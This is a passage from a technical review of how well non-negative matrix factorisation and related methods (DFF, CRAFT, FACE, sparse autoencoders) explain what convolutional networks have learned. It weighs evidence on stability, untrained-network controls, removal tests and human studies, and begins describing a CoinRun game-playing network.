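The matching tasks in the other two studies, by Zhang and colleagues and by Colin and colleagues, would probably miss such errors. Both used new images, but chose ones that activated the factor strongly. A proper test of a name would also include images that fit the name but barely activate the factor, and images that activate the factor but don't fit the name.

### Understanding a factor and the network's use of it

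Most of what participants saw in these experiments, like DFF's factors, did not depend on any layer after the one under study. ICE is a partial exception because Zhang and colleagues used the classifier's final weights to choose which factors to show. But they chose the PCA components the same way, and people often failed to match those. The evidence that a factor mattered came from the weights rather than the participants.

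People can understand a factor perfectly even when it doesn't help the network tell two classes apart. Suppose a factor covers the sky behind aeroplanes. Participants could group its examples, call it "sky" and predict its heat map in new photographs without a mistake. But if its importance is the same for two types of aeroplane, it adds equally to both scores and doesn't affect which is higher.

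In the CRAFT study, people predicted the classifier's answers, which comes closer to testing whether the factors are useful to them. But they may predict correctly for reasons unrelated to the factors. For example, anyone who recognises a motorbike can guess that a good classifier will label it "motorbike".

People's failure to understand a component is weak evidence that the network ignores it. Of the three methods compared in ICE, PCA had the highest fidelity and the lowest matching scores, so its components together kept the information behind the classifier's predictions in a form that people found hard to understand. People may also fail to understand a component because the examples are badly chosen, the heat maps are too coarse, or the pattern is unfamiliar.

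The study of single channels provides a more direct comparison, because Colin and colleagues also measured how much the class score fell when they set a channel or an NMF direction to zero. In the 2024 version, they reported that removing NMF directions had a larger effect than removing channels in every block of ResNet50 except the first. In the version published in 2026 as *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, which also covers VGG-16, they reported that removing NMF directions had no more effect than removing channels in ResNet50 and only slightly more in VGG-16. NMF therefore made the patterns easier for people to recognise, but it did not find patterns that ResNet50 relied on more than its channels.

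## Whether factors survive a change of run, rank or network

NMF starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same photographs can give different factors. If a second run divided the motorbike wheel into left and right, the original top-and-bottom split would be weak evidence about the network, because both divisions would fit the activations about equally well. A split that recurs in every run reflects a stable pattern in the activations. That pattern may still come from the photographs, because most show bodywork above the wheel and road below, and even an untrained network might respond differently to the two.

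Repeating the factorisation from a new random start shows only whether the algorithm reaches the same solution. Changing the photographs shows whether a factor depends on particular images, and changing k shows whether it depends on the number of factors allowed. Only changing the network can separate what training produced from what the images already contained.

### Repeated runs of DFF

Collins and colleagues ran DFF on the iCoseg photographs from several random starts and plotted how much the average IoU varied. That average is weak evidence of whether the same factors recurred. If one run splits a wheel into top and bottom and another splits it into left and right, each half has an IoU of at most 50% with the wheel, so the two runs can score the same. Collins and colleagues report no repeated runs for the motorbikes.

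The average IoU was highest with three to five factors, partly because the annotators had not divided the objects into finer parts. To choose the number of factors, k, without labels, one could take the largest value at which the factorisation consistently produces the same factors from different initialisations.

One could test the wheel split by running DFF many times on random halves of the motorbike photographs, with k from 3 to 6. If one wheel factor almost always sat above the other, the split would not depend on a particular initialisation or a few photographs.

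### Stability, sparsity and reconstruction

Researchers usually measure stability by comparing directions rather than heat maps. For directions with no negative entries, the cosine similarity is 1 if they mix the channels in the same proportions and 0 if they share no channels. The order of the factors is arbitrary, so the stability score uses the matching with the highest average similarity. Suppose one run gives the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another gives (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). Matching (1, 0) with its copy and (0, 1) with (0.6, 0.8) gives similarities of 1 and 0.8, which average 0.9. The other matching averages 0.3, so the score is 0.9.

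Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, compared NMF with PCA and k-means in this way. They used three CNNs (EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2) and ten ImageNet classes, and factorised the activations just before the final classification step. To measure stability, they extracted components from different subsets of 1,000 images and compared the directions. Their instability score is lower for closer matches, so it is presumably one minus the average similarity. They also measured the reconstruction error relative to the activations, and sparsity, which is the share of strengths equal to zero. These are the results for each network:

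| Network | Method | Relative error | Sparsity | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | PCA | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| | NMF | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| | K-means | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| ResNet50 | PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| | NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| | K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| MobileNetV2 | PCA | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| | NMF | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| | K-means | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

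NMF came between the other two methods on every measure. Its error was close to PCA's, which is the lowest possible, and its directions changed much less than PCA's when the images changed. Fel and colleagues concluded that NMF strikes a balance and used it for the rest of their work. They also found that all three methods generally did better in ResNet50's last block of layers than in earlier blocks, which supports DFF's choice of a late layer.

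K-means assigns each image to a single component, so a sparsity of 0.95 implies about 20 components. If NMF also had 20, an average image used about six of them in EfficientNetV2, eleven in ResNet50 and seven in MobileNetV2, which is far from one factor per part. These layers also have no spatial positions, so the results concern factors of whole images, not how factors divide an object such as a wheel.

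Part of NMF's advantage over PCA comes from the use of cosine similarity as the measure. Directions without negative entries can't be opposite, so they look fairly similar even when they are unrelated. Two directions with many entries, all random numbers between 0 and 1, have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. The similarity is about 0 for two random directions with equally many positive and negative entries. A fair comparison would subtract the similarity expected by chance for each method.

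Two factorisations can also have similar directions but different heat maps. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has an exact factorisation with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and overlapping heat maps. It has another with directions (2, 1) and (1, 2) and heat maps that do not overlap. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of directions is 0.89, higher than the 0.86 that NMF's score for ResNet50 appears to represent. Comparisons of DFF results should therefore include the heat maps as well as the directions.

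### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Newer studies mostly use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which reconstruct activations better than NMF-type methods but are often less stable. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained each method four times on the same data, changing only the random seed. They used semi-NMF and convex NMF, which builds its directions from the activations themselves, instead of ordinary NMF because some activations were negative.

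Their main figures are for DINOv2, a vision transformer, with 2,000 directions per method. R² is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction accounts for. Stability is the average cosine similarity between matched directions, and coherence is the highest similarity between any two directions within a single run.

| Method | R² (%) | Stability | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | 67.4 | 0.925 | 0.999 |
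| Convex NMF | 55.5 | 0.933 | 0.999 |
| Standard SAE | 83.9 | 0.710 | 0.838 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5 | 0.542 | 0.728 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9 | 0.539 | 0.560 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3 | 0.927 | 0.973 |

TopK and JumpReLU SAEs differ from the standard kind in how they limit the number of active features. Both reconstructed the activations well, but their directions changed a lot between runs. Fel and colleagues suggest that a stability near 0.5 means roughly that half the concepts return and half are new. The same average could arise if every direction returned considerably changed, so one would need to look at the individual similarities to tell which happened.

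Semi-NMF and convex NMF were much more stable, but their directions may also have been easier to match. When many directions resemble one another, a direction from one run is more likely to have a close match in the next. A coherence of 0.999 shows only that at least one pair of directions was nearly identical, but the stable rank suggests that the similarity was more widespread. The stable rank is low when a few dimensions account for most of the directions' total squared length, and it was 5.4 for semi-NMF and 142 for the TopK SAE.

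Stability can also come from the rules of a method. The relaxed archetypal SAE reached a stability of 0.927 because every direction had to stay close to a weighted average of 32,000 typical activations, which the researchers had fixed in advance. This rule seems sensible because it keeps the directions near activations that the network produces. But a method that ignored the activations and always returned the same directions would have a stability of 1. A stable factor is therefore good evidence only if the method could easily have returned something else.

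These results extend only partly to DFF. The researchers trained semi-NMF and convex NMF by gradient descent, with a penalty on the strengths, and used hundreds of times as many directions as DFF. They plotted the same trade-off between stability and reconstruction for other networks, including the CNN ConvNeXt. They did not test ordinary NMF with three or four factors on photographs of one kind of object.

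### Tests with known answers

A method can return the same wrong answer every time, so researchers test whether it recovers concepts they have labelled or planted in the images.

In the most thorough recent test of this kind, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (June 2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of two vision transformers, DINOv2 and CLIP. They did not test NMF or a CNN. They used bird photographs with labels such as belly pattern, and everyday scenes labelled with the objects present. For each label, they looked for a small group of SAE features where at least one was active in the images with the label and none was active in the other images.

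Grouping features is useful when a method splits a concept between factors. Suppose annotators label eight grid positions as wheel, and two factors cover four each. Each factor alone finds half the positions with no false detections, for an F1 score of 0.67 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of positions found). Together they score 1. Comparing the group score with the single scores would show that the wheel had been found but split between two factors. But Klotz and colleagues used labels for whole images rather than for positions. Both halves of a wheel appear in the same photographs, so their test as it stands could not detect the split.

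They also used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one property, such as a plain breast changed to a spotted one. Their TAPAScore is the rate at which features matched to the added property switch on, plus the rate at which features matched to the removed property switch off. If the spotted-breast features switched on in 40 of 100 pairs and the plain-breast features switched off in 30, with no changes the other way, the score would be 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

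For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, the match with the labels generally improved as the number of features grew, up to 2,048, but the TAPAScore, which measures responses to the edits, peaked early and then fell sharply. Some of the improvement in matching is due to chance, because a larger set of features is more likely to include a lucky match. Klotz and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the score of an SAE with random weights. The same correction would help when comparing DFF's overlap with labelled parts at different values of k.

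Tests with random weights also showed weaknesses in older measures. The TAPAScore fell almost to zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations, and the label-matching scores fell clearly. But a measure of whether each feature responds to a single kind of image hardly changed, and a measure of how well the features preserve the similarities between images was higher for the untrained SAE than for trained ones. A high score on either of these last two measures would therefore be weak evidence that a decomposition had found anything.

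Comparing motorbike photographs before and after editing out the road would show whether the factor for the motorbike's lower half depends on the road.

*Archetypal SAE* includes a planted test that comes closer to NMF. Fel and colleagues made twelve sets of collages, each showing four objects from a collection of 9 to 20, such as gems or birds. They ran the collages through a network, averaged the activations over each image, and gave every method as many directions as there were objects. For each object, they chose the direction and threshold that best predicted whether it was present. With ResNet50, semi-NMF was right 83.3% of the time, convex NMF 75.8%, PCA 82.9%, a TopK SAE 81.5% and the archetypal SAE 96.3%.

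The lower figures are less impressive than they look. If the four objects in a collage are all different, five of the nine possible objects are absent, so always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time. With 20 objects, it would be right 80% of the time. Semi-NMF therefore did not do much better than always answering "absent". Convex NMF did worst of all the methods on DINOv2, at 76.5%, although it had the highest stability on that network in the earlier comparison, so its stability evidently did not mean that it had found the right objects.

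DFF might do better on the same collages because it keeps the grid positions separate, and most positions would respond mainly to one object. Averaging the activations mixes the four objects into one list of numbers. ResNet50's activations contain no negative values before rescaling, so one could also run ordinary NMF on them.

Sometimes an image contains more than one correct set of parts, and the method determines which set appears. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several kinds of SAE directly on the pixels of handwritten digits. The most frequently active features of the standard kind resembled whole digits, while those of the others resembled pen strokes. In one SAE that selected its features one after another, the most frequently used features were strokes, and those with the highest average strength were digits. No image network was involved,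 so the differences came entirely from the SAEs. Similarly, a wheel and half a wheel may both be in a CNN's activations, and the rules of NMF and the value of k would influence which one becomes a factor.

### Factors in separately trained networks

If a factor appears in only one network, it may be an accident of that network's training. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, developed a way to check whether one network's factors are also present in another. They cut photographs of one class into patches and factorised each network's activations separately into ten concepts, following CRAFT. They then predicted the strength of each concept in one network from a weighted sum of the other network's activations, with a penalty that kept most weights at zero. The similarity score is the correlation between predicted and actual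 strengths.

Kondapaneni and colleagues compared ResNet-18 with ResNet-50, ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, and two pairs of transformers. Most concepts had a correlation above 0.6. At 0.6, the predictions account for 36% of the variation in a concept's strength, so many of these concepts were only partly shared. As expected, networks predicted their own concepts considerably better. When the researchers varied the random seed and training data of a ResNet-18, they found "intuitive changes in similarity".

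Some concepts that mattered to one network's decisions were poorly represented in the other. In photographs of barbells, one ResNet-50 concept responded to hands and arms lifting the bar. Predictions of this concept's activation from the transformer's activations were too high for weight plates and gym equipment, and too low for people around the equipment. The transformer apparently had no close equivalent, although both networks had learned to classify the same ImageNet categories.

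Examples can hide such differences. Two concepts may share their ten strongest images but have unrelated strengths on all the others. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore also showed the patches where the prediction was furthest above or below the true strength. The same precaution would help when comparing factors from two runs of DFF, especially because researchers often print the clearest photographs.

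A high similarity score does not show that the other network would produce the same factor. The prediction can draw on any of the other network's activations, including weak ones that NMF would not capture. If a second network's activations could predict a factor for the top of a wheel, they must distinguish the top from the rest, but NMF might still give that network a single factor for the whole wheel. Testing whether the second network also has a separate factor for the top would require factorising both networks and comparing their heat maps on the same photographs.

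Kondapaneni and colleagues also planted a concept through training. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on bird photographs, some of which they had marked with a small pink square at a random position. For one network, the square appeared on 70% of the photographs of the common eider, a duck, and on no other species, so it helped to identify that species. For the other network, the square appeared on half the photographs of every species, so it did not help to identify any of them. Both networks reached an accuracy of about 34%.

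When the researchers tested both networks on eiders with the pink square, one of the first network's concepts responded to the square. The second network's activations predicted two of the first network's other concepts well, but not this one, where the correlation was about zero. The networks had the same architecture and test images, so the difference must have come from training. A factor can therefore reveal something a network has learned, not just something in the images. However, a pink square that identifies a species is an unusually clear case, and there was no similar manipulation for the parts of a wheel.

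### The missing control: an untrained CNN

Collins and colleagues did not run DFF on a CNN with random weights. The comparisons by Fel and colleagues and by Kondapaneni and colleagues also used trained networks. Klotz and colleagues tested random SAEs, but they applied them to trained networks, so their test does not show what NMF finds in an untrained one.

An untrained CNN is a useful comparison because its activations are far from random noise. Its filters have random weights but still respond differently to different colours and edges. Overlapping patches would make the heat maps smooth, and the image borders could leave traces of position. NMF might well find factors for sky, grass or a dark tyre.

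The control would keep the architecture, photographs, layer and k the same and replace the learned weights with random ones. It would need several sets of random weights, since one set might match the trained network by chance. Scoring the resulting heat maps against labelled parts would also provide a baseline for DFF. DFF's IoU of about 41% for cows' heads would be strong evidence of learned parts if untrained networks scored 10%, but weak evidence if they scored 35%.

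If the untrained networks never separated the top of a wheel from the bottom, training would be the likely source of the split. If they regularly did, the images and the architecture would be enough to explain why NMF finds it. Even then, the trained network might use the split, because its later layers could have learned to rely on a pattern that existed before training.

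## Whether an image classifier's output depends on the factors

A factor can recur in every run and still have no effect on the class a network predicts. Researchers test for an effect by replacing all the activations at the factorised layer, removing single factors, or estimating each factor's share of the output.

### Replacing, removing and weighing factors

A replacement test swaps the activations A for their reconstruction HW. If the output hardly changes, the k factors together hold most of the information that the later layers use. A removal test measures how much the output changes when one factor is removed, for instance by setting its strengths in H to zero. One study of a game-playing network removed factors by editing the network's weights instead. An importance estimate, such as the total Sobol index, assigns each factor a share of the output's variation.

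Even random directions can reconstruct activations well, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that the network uses any single factor. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) analyses classifiers that convert activations into concept scores before they choose a class. If the activations vary in only m dimensions, m or more scores computed along random directions are almost always enough to recover them exactly. The output then stays the same, although the directions mean nothing. DFF's three or four factors are too few for this to happen, but it might happen with a method that uses hundreds of directions.

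Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested published measures of fidelity by making explanations more and more random and checking whether each measure's score got worse, as it should. The measures that rely on reconstruction, including the one Zhang and colleagues used for ICE, failed this test. Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, which predicts the scores of all classes from a sum of the factors' strengths weighted by their importances, passed. By this measure, many methods whose concepts look convincing did not represent the network's computation well.

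A removal test examines a single factor, but it can miss that factor's effect when another factor can substitute for it. Suppose a photograph scores 10 for "motorbike", with 4 from the factor for the top of the wheel, 4 from the factor for the bottom and 2 from everything else. It scores 5 for "bus", whichever wheel factors are present. Removing either wheel factor leaves 6 for "motorbike", so the prediction stays the same. Removing both leaves 2, and the network predicts "bus". An experimenter who removed one factor at a time and looked only at the predicted class would conclude that neither wheel factor mattered.

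Removing a factor can also make it look more important than it is. Kumar and Ahuja point out that setting a concept to zero may not delete it completely and may disturb other concepts. The altered activations may also be unlike any that a real image produces, and a network can behave unpredictably on such activations, so a drop in the score may come partly from this rather than from the loss of the factor.

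### Low-rank activations and memorisation

Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, used replacement tests to detect whether a network had memorised its training images. They argued that if ReLU sets the same channels to zero for every image in a group, the layer is linear for that group, because one could delete those channels, leave out ReLU and get the same result.

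If different images have zeros in different channels, the layer can be thought of as a set of switches, each of which turns on a fixed set of channels. The more switches it takes to reproduce the pattern of zeros, the further the layer is from linear. The number needed is at most the non-negative rank, the smallest k that allows an exact NMF. For two images with activations (2, 1, 0) and (4, 3, 0), one switch is enough because the zeros are in the same channel, but the non-negative rank is 2.

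Computing the non-negative rank is NP-hard and real activations are noisy, so the researchers replaced the activations with NMF reconstructions at many values of k, the number of factors, and plotted the network's accuracy against k. If accuracy is high at small k, a few factors are enough for the network to classify those images.

They trained CNNs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and varied the share of random labels in six steps from none to all. A network can learn a random label only by memorising the image. They trained ten networks at each step, and every network learned its training labels perfectly. They then took 50 images from each class and factorised the activations for each class separately, with one matrix row per grid position, as in DFF.

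In deep layers, networks that had memorised more labels lost more accuracy when the researchers replaced their activations with low-rank versions. Except for the networks trained only on random labels, the curves were similar up to about the middle of the network, then separated according to how much each network had memorised. In the last convolutional layer, images with the same label came together again, as they must for the network to classify them all correctly.

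The curves also predicted how well networks trained on correct labels would do on new images. The researchers trained 96 such networks with different settings and summarised each curve by the area under it. This area had a correlation of −0.82 with the drop in performance on new images, so networks that lost less accuracy under low-rank NMF tended to generalise better. When the researchers set random channels to zero instead, the correlation was −0.61. PCA preserved accuracy at smaller k than NMF did, but was worse at detecting memorisation.

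In his thesis, *Evaluating and Interpreting Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Collins derived an upper bound on memorisation from the non-negative rank. He argued that a network generalises by discarding irrelevant differences between images, which leaves similar images with similar activations. A network that memorises individual images can't discard as much. This is evidence that the simple structure NMF finds comes partly from what a network has learned, but it concerns the factors as a set, not any single factor.

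Collins and colleagues also tested VGG-19, the network that DFF analysed. They used 50 ImageNet classes with 50 training images each and compressed the three deepest convolutional layers. When they factorised one class at a time, a small k raised accuracy above the network's original level, and accuracy fell back to that level as k grew. Accuracy regained its original level only at a large k when they factorised many classes together.

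They describe the improvement as denoising, but it also means that the network's outputs changed. If a network recognises 40 of 50 motorbikes before the replacement and 46 after it, its classification has changed for at least six photographs. With k = 1, the activations at every position become a multiple of one direction shared by all 50 photographs, so the activations for an unusual motorbike become more like those for a typical one. Grouping the photographs by class also gives the factorisation information about the correct label. Accuracy on a single class can therefore overstate how well the factors preserve the network's original classifications.

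The accuracy curves also suggest a way to test whether the network needs to distinguish the top of a motorbike wheel from the bottom. With a single factor, the reconstructed top and bottom can differ in strength but not in their mixture of channels. If the network still classifies motorbikes correctly, it does not need the difference in mixture to do so. VGG-19's high accuracy at small k makes this plausible, although two or three factors could still separate the top from the bottom.

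In a removal test, the researchers subtracted the reconstruction from the activations and passed only the remainder to the rest of the network. VGG-19's accuracy fell sharply. Among the smaller networks, those that had not memorised random labels lost the most accuracy when the researchers removed NMF or PCA directions, but the least when they removed random channels. Networks that generalise therefore depend heavily on the strongest patterns in their activations. But removing PCA directions had the same effect, so the result is not evidence that NMF divides those patterns better. The remainder also contains negative numbers, which a ReLU layer never outputs, and these may explain some of the lost accuracy.

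### How CRAFT finds and ranks factors

Collins's tests treat the factors as a group. In *CRAFT* (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization for Explainability), Thomas Fel and his co-authors wanted to know how much each factor affects a particular class score. They start with images that the network assigns to that class, correctly or not, so that the factors can also reflect the network's mistakes.

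CRAFT takes crops from these images and enlarges each one to the network's input size. An earlier method, ACE, cut out irregular segments and filled in the surroundings with a constant colour, which can introduce artificial patterns. Crops avoid this problem, and many networks are trained on crops. The network processes each crop, and CRAFT averages each channel over all positions to produce one row of the activation matrix. NMF then reduces this matrix to 25 factors.

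For a new image, CRAFT keeps the directions fixed, as ICE does, and solves a non-negative least squares problem to find the strengths that best reproduce the image's activations. Suppose the directions are (2, 1) and (0, 1). An image with activations (4, 5) gets strengths of 2 and 3, which fit exactly. For activations of (4, 1), an exact fit would need strengths of 2 and −1. Since CRAFT doesn't allow negative strengths, the best fit has strengths of 1.8 and 0, with a squared error of 0.8.

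To estimate the factors' importance, CRAFT multiplies each strength by a separate random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and records the class score. After many repetitions, it calculates each factor's total Sobol index, which is the average variance in the score that remains when all the other factors stay fixed, divided by the score's total variance. An interaction counts towards the index of every factor involved, so the indices can add up to more than 100%. For example, if the score were the product of two strengths, each factor would have an index of 4/7, or about 57%.

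When the score is a plain sum, each factor's index is proportional to the square of its contribution. In the motorbike example, contributions of 4, 4 and 2 give indices of 44%, 44% and 11%. If NMF had produced one factor for the whole wheel, the contributions would be 8 and 2 and the indices 94% and 6%. Splitting the wheel into two factors more than halves the largest index, although the network and the photograph are the same. A Sobol index therefore measures how much a factor matters within one factorisation. It also has no sign, so a factor that lowers the score can rank as high as one that raises it.

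Averaging over positions removes the information that DFF uses for its heat maps, so CRAFT instead differentiates through the least squares problem to calculate how a small change to each pixel would change a factor's strength. It then passes the result to a standard attribution method to make the heat map. A DFF heat map shows where a factor's direction is strong in the activations, whereas a CRAFT heat map shows which parts of the image affect the factor's strength.

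Activations of images from the same class become more alike towards the end of a network, so one factor can combine several patterns. If a factor is hard to understand, CRAFT's last step is to apply NMF recursively. It takes the 10% of crops where the factor is strongest and factorises their activations in an earlier layer. For the class "parachute", this divided a factor into several sub-concepts.

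### Chain saws, heads and jeans

For the class "chain saw", *CRAFT* shows six influential factors from ResNet50V2. Judging by their example crops, two appear to be parts of the saw, the engine and the blade. The other four appear to be a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Photographs of chain saws often show someone cutting wood outdoors, so these four can also help a classifier recognise the class.

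NMF can find a factor for heads whether or not the classifier uses them. The evidence that the classifier does use them comes from the Sobol indices, which are calculated from the class score. Even a high index doesn't show that heads help the classifier distinguish chain saws from similar machines.

Unlike the halves of the wheel, heads and jeans are not parts of the object being classified, so labels for the parts of a chain saw would omit them. If the classifier responds to people in work clothes, the factors have revealed something that those labels could not.

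CRAFT uses similar factors to explain mistakes. ResNet50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel", and the two most influential factors appeared to be dirt and ski trousers, which are common in photographs of people shovelling snow. This explanation is plausible, but CRAFT learned the factors from images that the network had labelled "shovel". If none of those images contained a spacesuit, CRAFT could only match the astronaut's legs to the closest factor it had. The name "ski trousers" may therefore describe the images that produced the factor better than what the network detected in the astronaut photograph. Adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier err, can also shift the mixture of factors, so factors learned from ordinary photographs may describe these images poorly.

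The researchers also ran CRAFT on a ResNet50V2 with random weights, a control that DFF lacks. The three factors they show for "chain saw" mainly group crops by colour and look very different from those of the trained network. This makes it more likely that training produced the factors for engines, blades and heads. It is weaker evidence for the vegetation and jeans factors, since colour alone could pick out green leaves and blue cloth. The researchers checked only one class and compared the factors by looking at examples, without measuring similarity.

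### How CRAFT performed in tests

To check the importance estimates, the researchers removed factors from the most to the least important and recorded the drop in the class score. In an insertion test, they added factors in the same order and recorded the rise. They used 100,000 ImageNet images and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. They compared the Sobol ranking with one from TCAV, an earlier method that ranks factors by the gradient of the score along each direction. With the Sobol ranking, the score fell more steeply as factors were removed and rose more steeply as they were added.

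We would expect the Sobol ranking to do well in the deletion test, because the Sobol index measures how the score responds when strengths fall towards zero, and the test sets them to zero. The Sobol ranking also did better than TCAV's when the components came from PCA and two other methods. The test therefore supports CRAFT's ranking of factors, but not the claim that NMF found the right ones. Fel and colleagues later described importance estimates as a form of attribution applied to concepts, and such estimates can share the weaknesses of attribution to pixels.

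The researchers also tested whether CRAFT helps people predict a classifier's answers. Participants studied photographs along with the classifier's predictions and explanations, then predicted its answers for new photographs without explanations. Each person completed three rounds, with five training examples and seven test images in each. One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves and had a bias for participants to discover. Another classified leaves, which are hard for non-experts, and the third distinguished red foxes from kit foxes and made errors that were hard to explain. These are the percentages of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds:

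| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Grad-CAM (heat maps of important regions) | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| ACE | 71.0 | 78.6 | 47.0 |
| CRAFT, examples of factors only | 84.8 | 84.6 | 52.8 |
| CRAFT, examples and heat maps | 94.5 | 86.1 | 52.2 |

CRAFT helped most with the biased classifier, where accuracy rose by 33 points. People without explanations also saw the photographs and predictions, so recognising the animals can't explain the gain. For leaves, the gain was 11 points, and SmoothGrad, an older heat-map method, did almost as well, at 85.0%. No explanation clearly helped with the foxes, and people who saw CRAFT's did little better than guessing between the two species. The groups that saw CRAFT's or ACE's explanations had only 22 to 32 people each.

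Factors can therefore help people discover what a classifier relies on, at least when it follows a fairly simple rule. But people might learn such a rule from one or two factors, so their success doesn't show that the classifier uses the rest.

A separate experiment tested the recursive step with 36 people who worked in machine learning and 37 who did not. They had to find the odd one out among five crops, four of which came from the same concept or sub-concept. The experts were right 70.2% of the time for concepts and 74.8% for sub-concepts, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.18). The others were right 61.1% of the time for concepts and 67.0% for sub-concepts (p = 0.043). When a crop belonged to both a concept and its sub-concept, both groups chose the sub-concept as the better match about three quarters of the time. This is weak evidence that the network treats the sub-concept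 as a unit, because a narrower group of images will usually match a crop better.

### Making the factorisation preserve predictions

NMF minimises the error in the activations, but a small error in an influential channel can change the prediction. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. The study replaced ResNet-34's activations with reconstructions, using only photographs the network had classified correctly, so any mistake had to come from the replacement. With CRAFT's factors, the network recognised only 40% of the trains. ICE's factors also notably reduced accuracy for some classes.

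The predicted class can stay the same while the network's confidence changes a lot. To measure this, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the class probabilities p from the original activations and the probabilities q from the reconstruction. It is the sum of p·log(p/q) over the classes, and is zero when the two sets match. If the network gave "motorbike" 90% and "bus" 10% with the original activations, and 60% and 40% with the reconstruction, the divergence would be 0.23, although the predicted class would still be "motorbike".

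FACE (Faithful Automatic Concept Extraction) adds this divergence to the usual objective and minimises

½‖A − HW‖² + λ·KL(p‖q),

where the user chooses λ to set how much the predictions count. FACE follows CRAFT in its use of crops and Sobol indices. The researchers compared the methods with 25 factors each, on ImageNet, COCO (everyday scenes) and CelebA (faces). These are the average divergences, where lower is better:

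| Network | Images | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | ImageNet | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| | COCO | 0.596 | 0.600 | 0.458 |
| | CelebA | 0.212 | 0.110 | 0.021 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 0.469 | 0.400 | 0.221 |
| | COCO | 0.631 | 0.793 | 0.296 |
| | CelebA | 0.121 | 0.160 | 0.022 |

ICE reconstructed the activations with the smallest error in all six comparisons, but its divergence was always higher than FACE's. A close reconstruction is therefore a poor guide to whether the predictions stay the same. FACE's reconstructions also change the predictions, and on ImageNet its average divergence is about as large as in the example where confidence falls from 90% to 60%.

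FACE also did better when the researchers removed factors in order of importance. On ImageNet with ResNet-34, its deletion score, roughly the average loss of accuracy over the removals, was 0.89, compared with 0.75 for CRAFT and 0.48 for ICE. Part of this difference may come from accuracy lost before any factors were removed, since a reconstruction that has already lost many correct answers has fewer left to lose.

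The added term may not be responsible for FACE's advantage on ImageNet, where Bhusal and colleagues set λ to 10⁻⁵. When they varied λ, the divergence was 0.302 both at this value and at 10⁻²⁵, where the term is far too small to matter, and it was higher at every value they tested above 10⁻⁵. But replacing the term with two alternatives raised the divergence from 0.220 to 0.279 and 0.315, which suggests that the term has some effect. The case for the term is stronger on CelebA, where they set λ to 10⁵ and FACE's divergence was far below CRAFT's.

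The starting values made a much larger difference. For the class "golf", FACE's average divergence fell from 1.49 with random starting values to 0.09 with values from a non-negative version of the singular value decomposition, and the deletion score rose from 0.39 to 0.92. Both sets of runs used the same activations and method, so whether a factor appears to matter can depend heavily on the starting values.

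The methods also disagree about which factors matter most. For rabbits, CRAFT's most important factor was the head, while FACE's was the fur on the body. For people with grey hair, CRAFT's was the hair, ICE's was the forehead and FACE's was other facial features. Bhusal and colleagues think FACE's answers are closer to what the network uses, but they had no independent record of what it uses. They also ran no study with people, so it isn't known whether preserving predictions makes factors harder to understand. Altering the fur or the head in the photographs would test the rabbit result without relying on either factorisation.

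## Removing factors from a game-playing network

When an experimenter removes a factor from an image classifier, it is often unclear how much of the drop in the score comes from losing the factor itself. Predictions can be sharper for a network that plays a video game. If the network detects circular saws through one factor, removing that factor should make it run into more saws but otherwise play as well as before. In 2020, Jacob Hilton and his co-authors tested this on a CNN that plays CoinRun.

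### Sixteen directions from the activations

In CoinRun, the player's character runs and jumps past moving enemies, saws and pits of lava to reach a coin at the right end of the level. A program generates the levels at random. The network receives one 64 × 64 pixel image at a time and has no memory, so the game paints two small squares in the top left corner whose shades show the character's horizontal and vertical speed.

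The network's policy gives a probability for each of nine actions, and its value function estimates the chance of reaching the coin, with a small discount for each step needed to get there. The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning for about two billion steps, rewarding it only for collecting the coin, and it learned to complete more than 99% of levels.

They concentrated on layer 2b, the third of five convolutional layers, which has 32 channels. Each position in this layer depends on a patch about 24 pixels wide, just over a third of the image's width, whereas in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 the patch spans most of the photograph. A factor in layer 2b is therefore more likely to belong to a single object.

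The researchers collected activations from a few thousand images of the game, arranged them by position and channel as DFF does, and ran NMF with 16 factors. For each direction, they cut out the image patches with the strongest responses and wrote a label by hand. They had also tried generating images to activate a chosen direction. This works well for classifiers trained on photographs, but here it produced only featureless clouds of colour.

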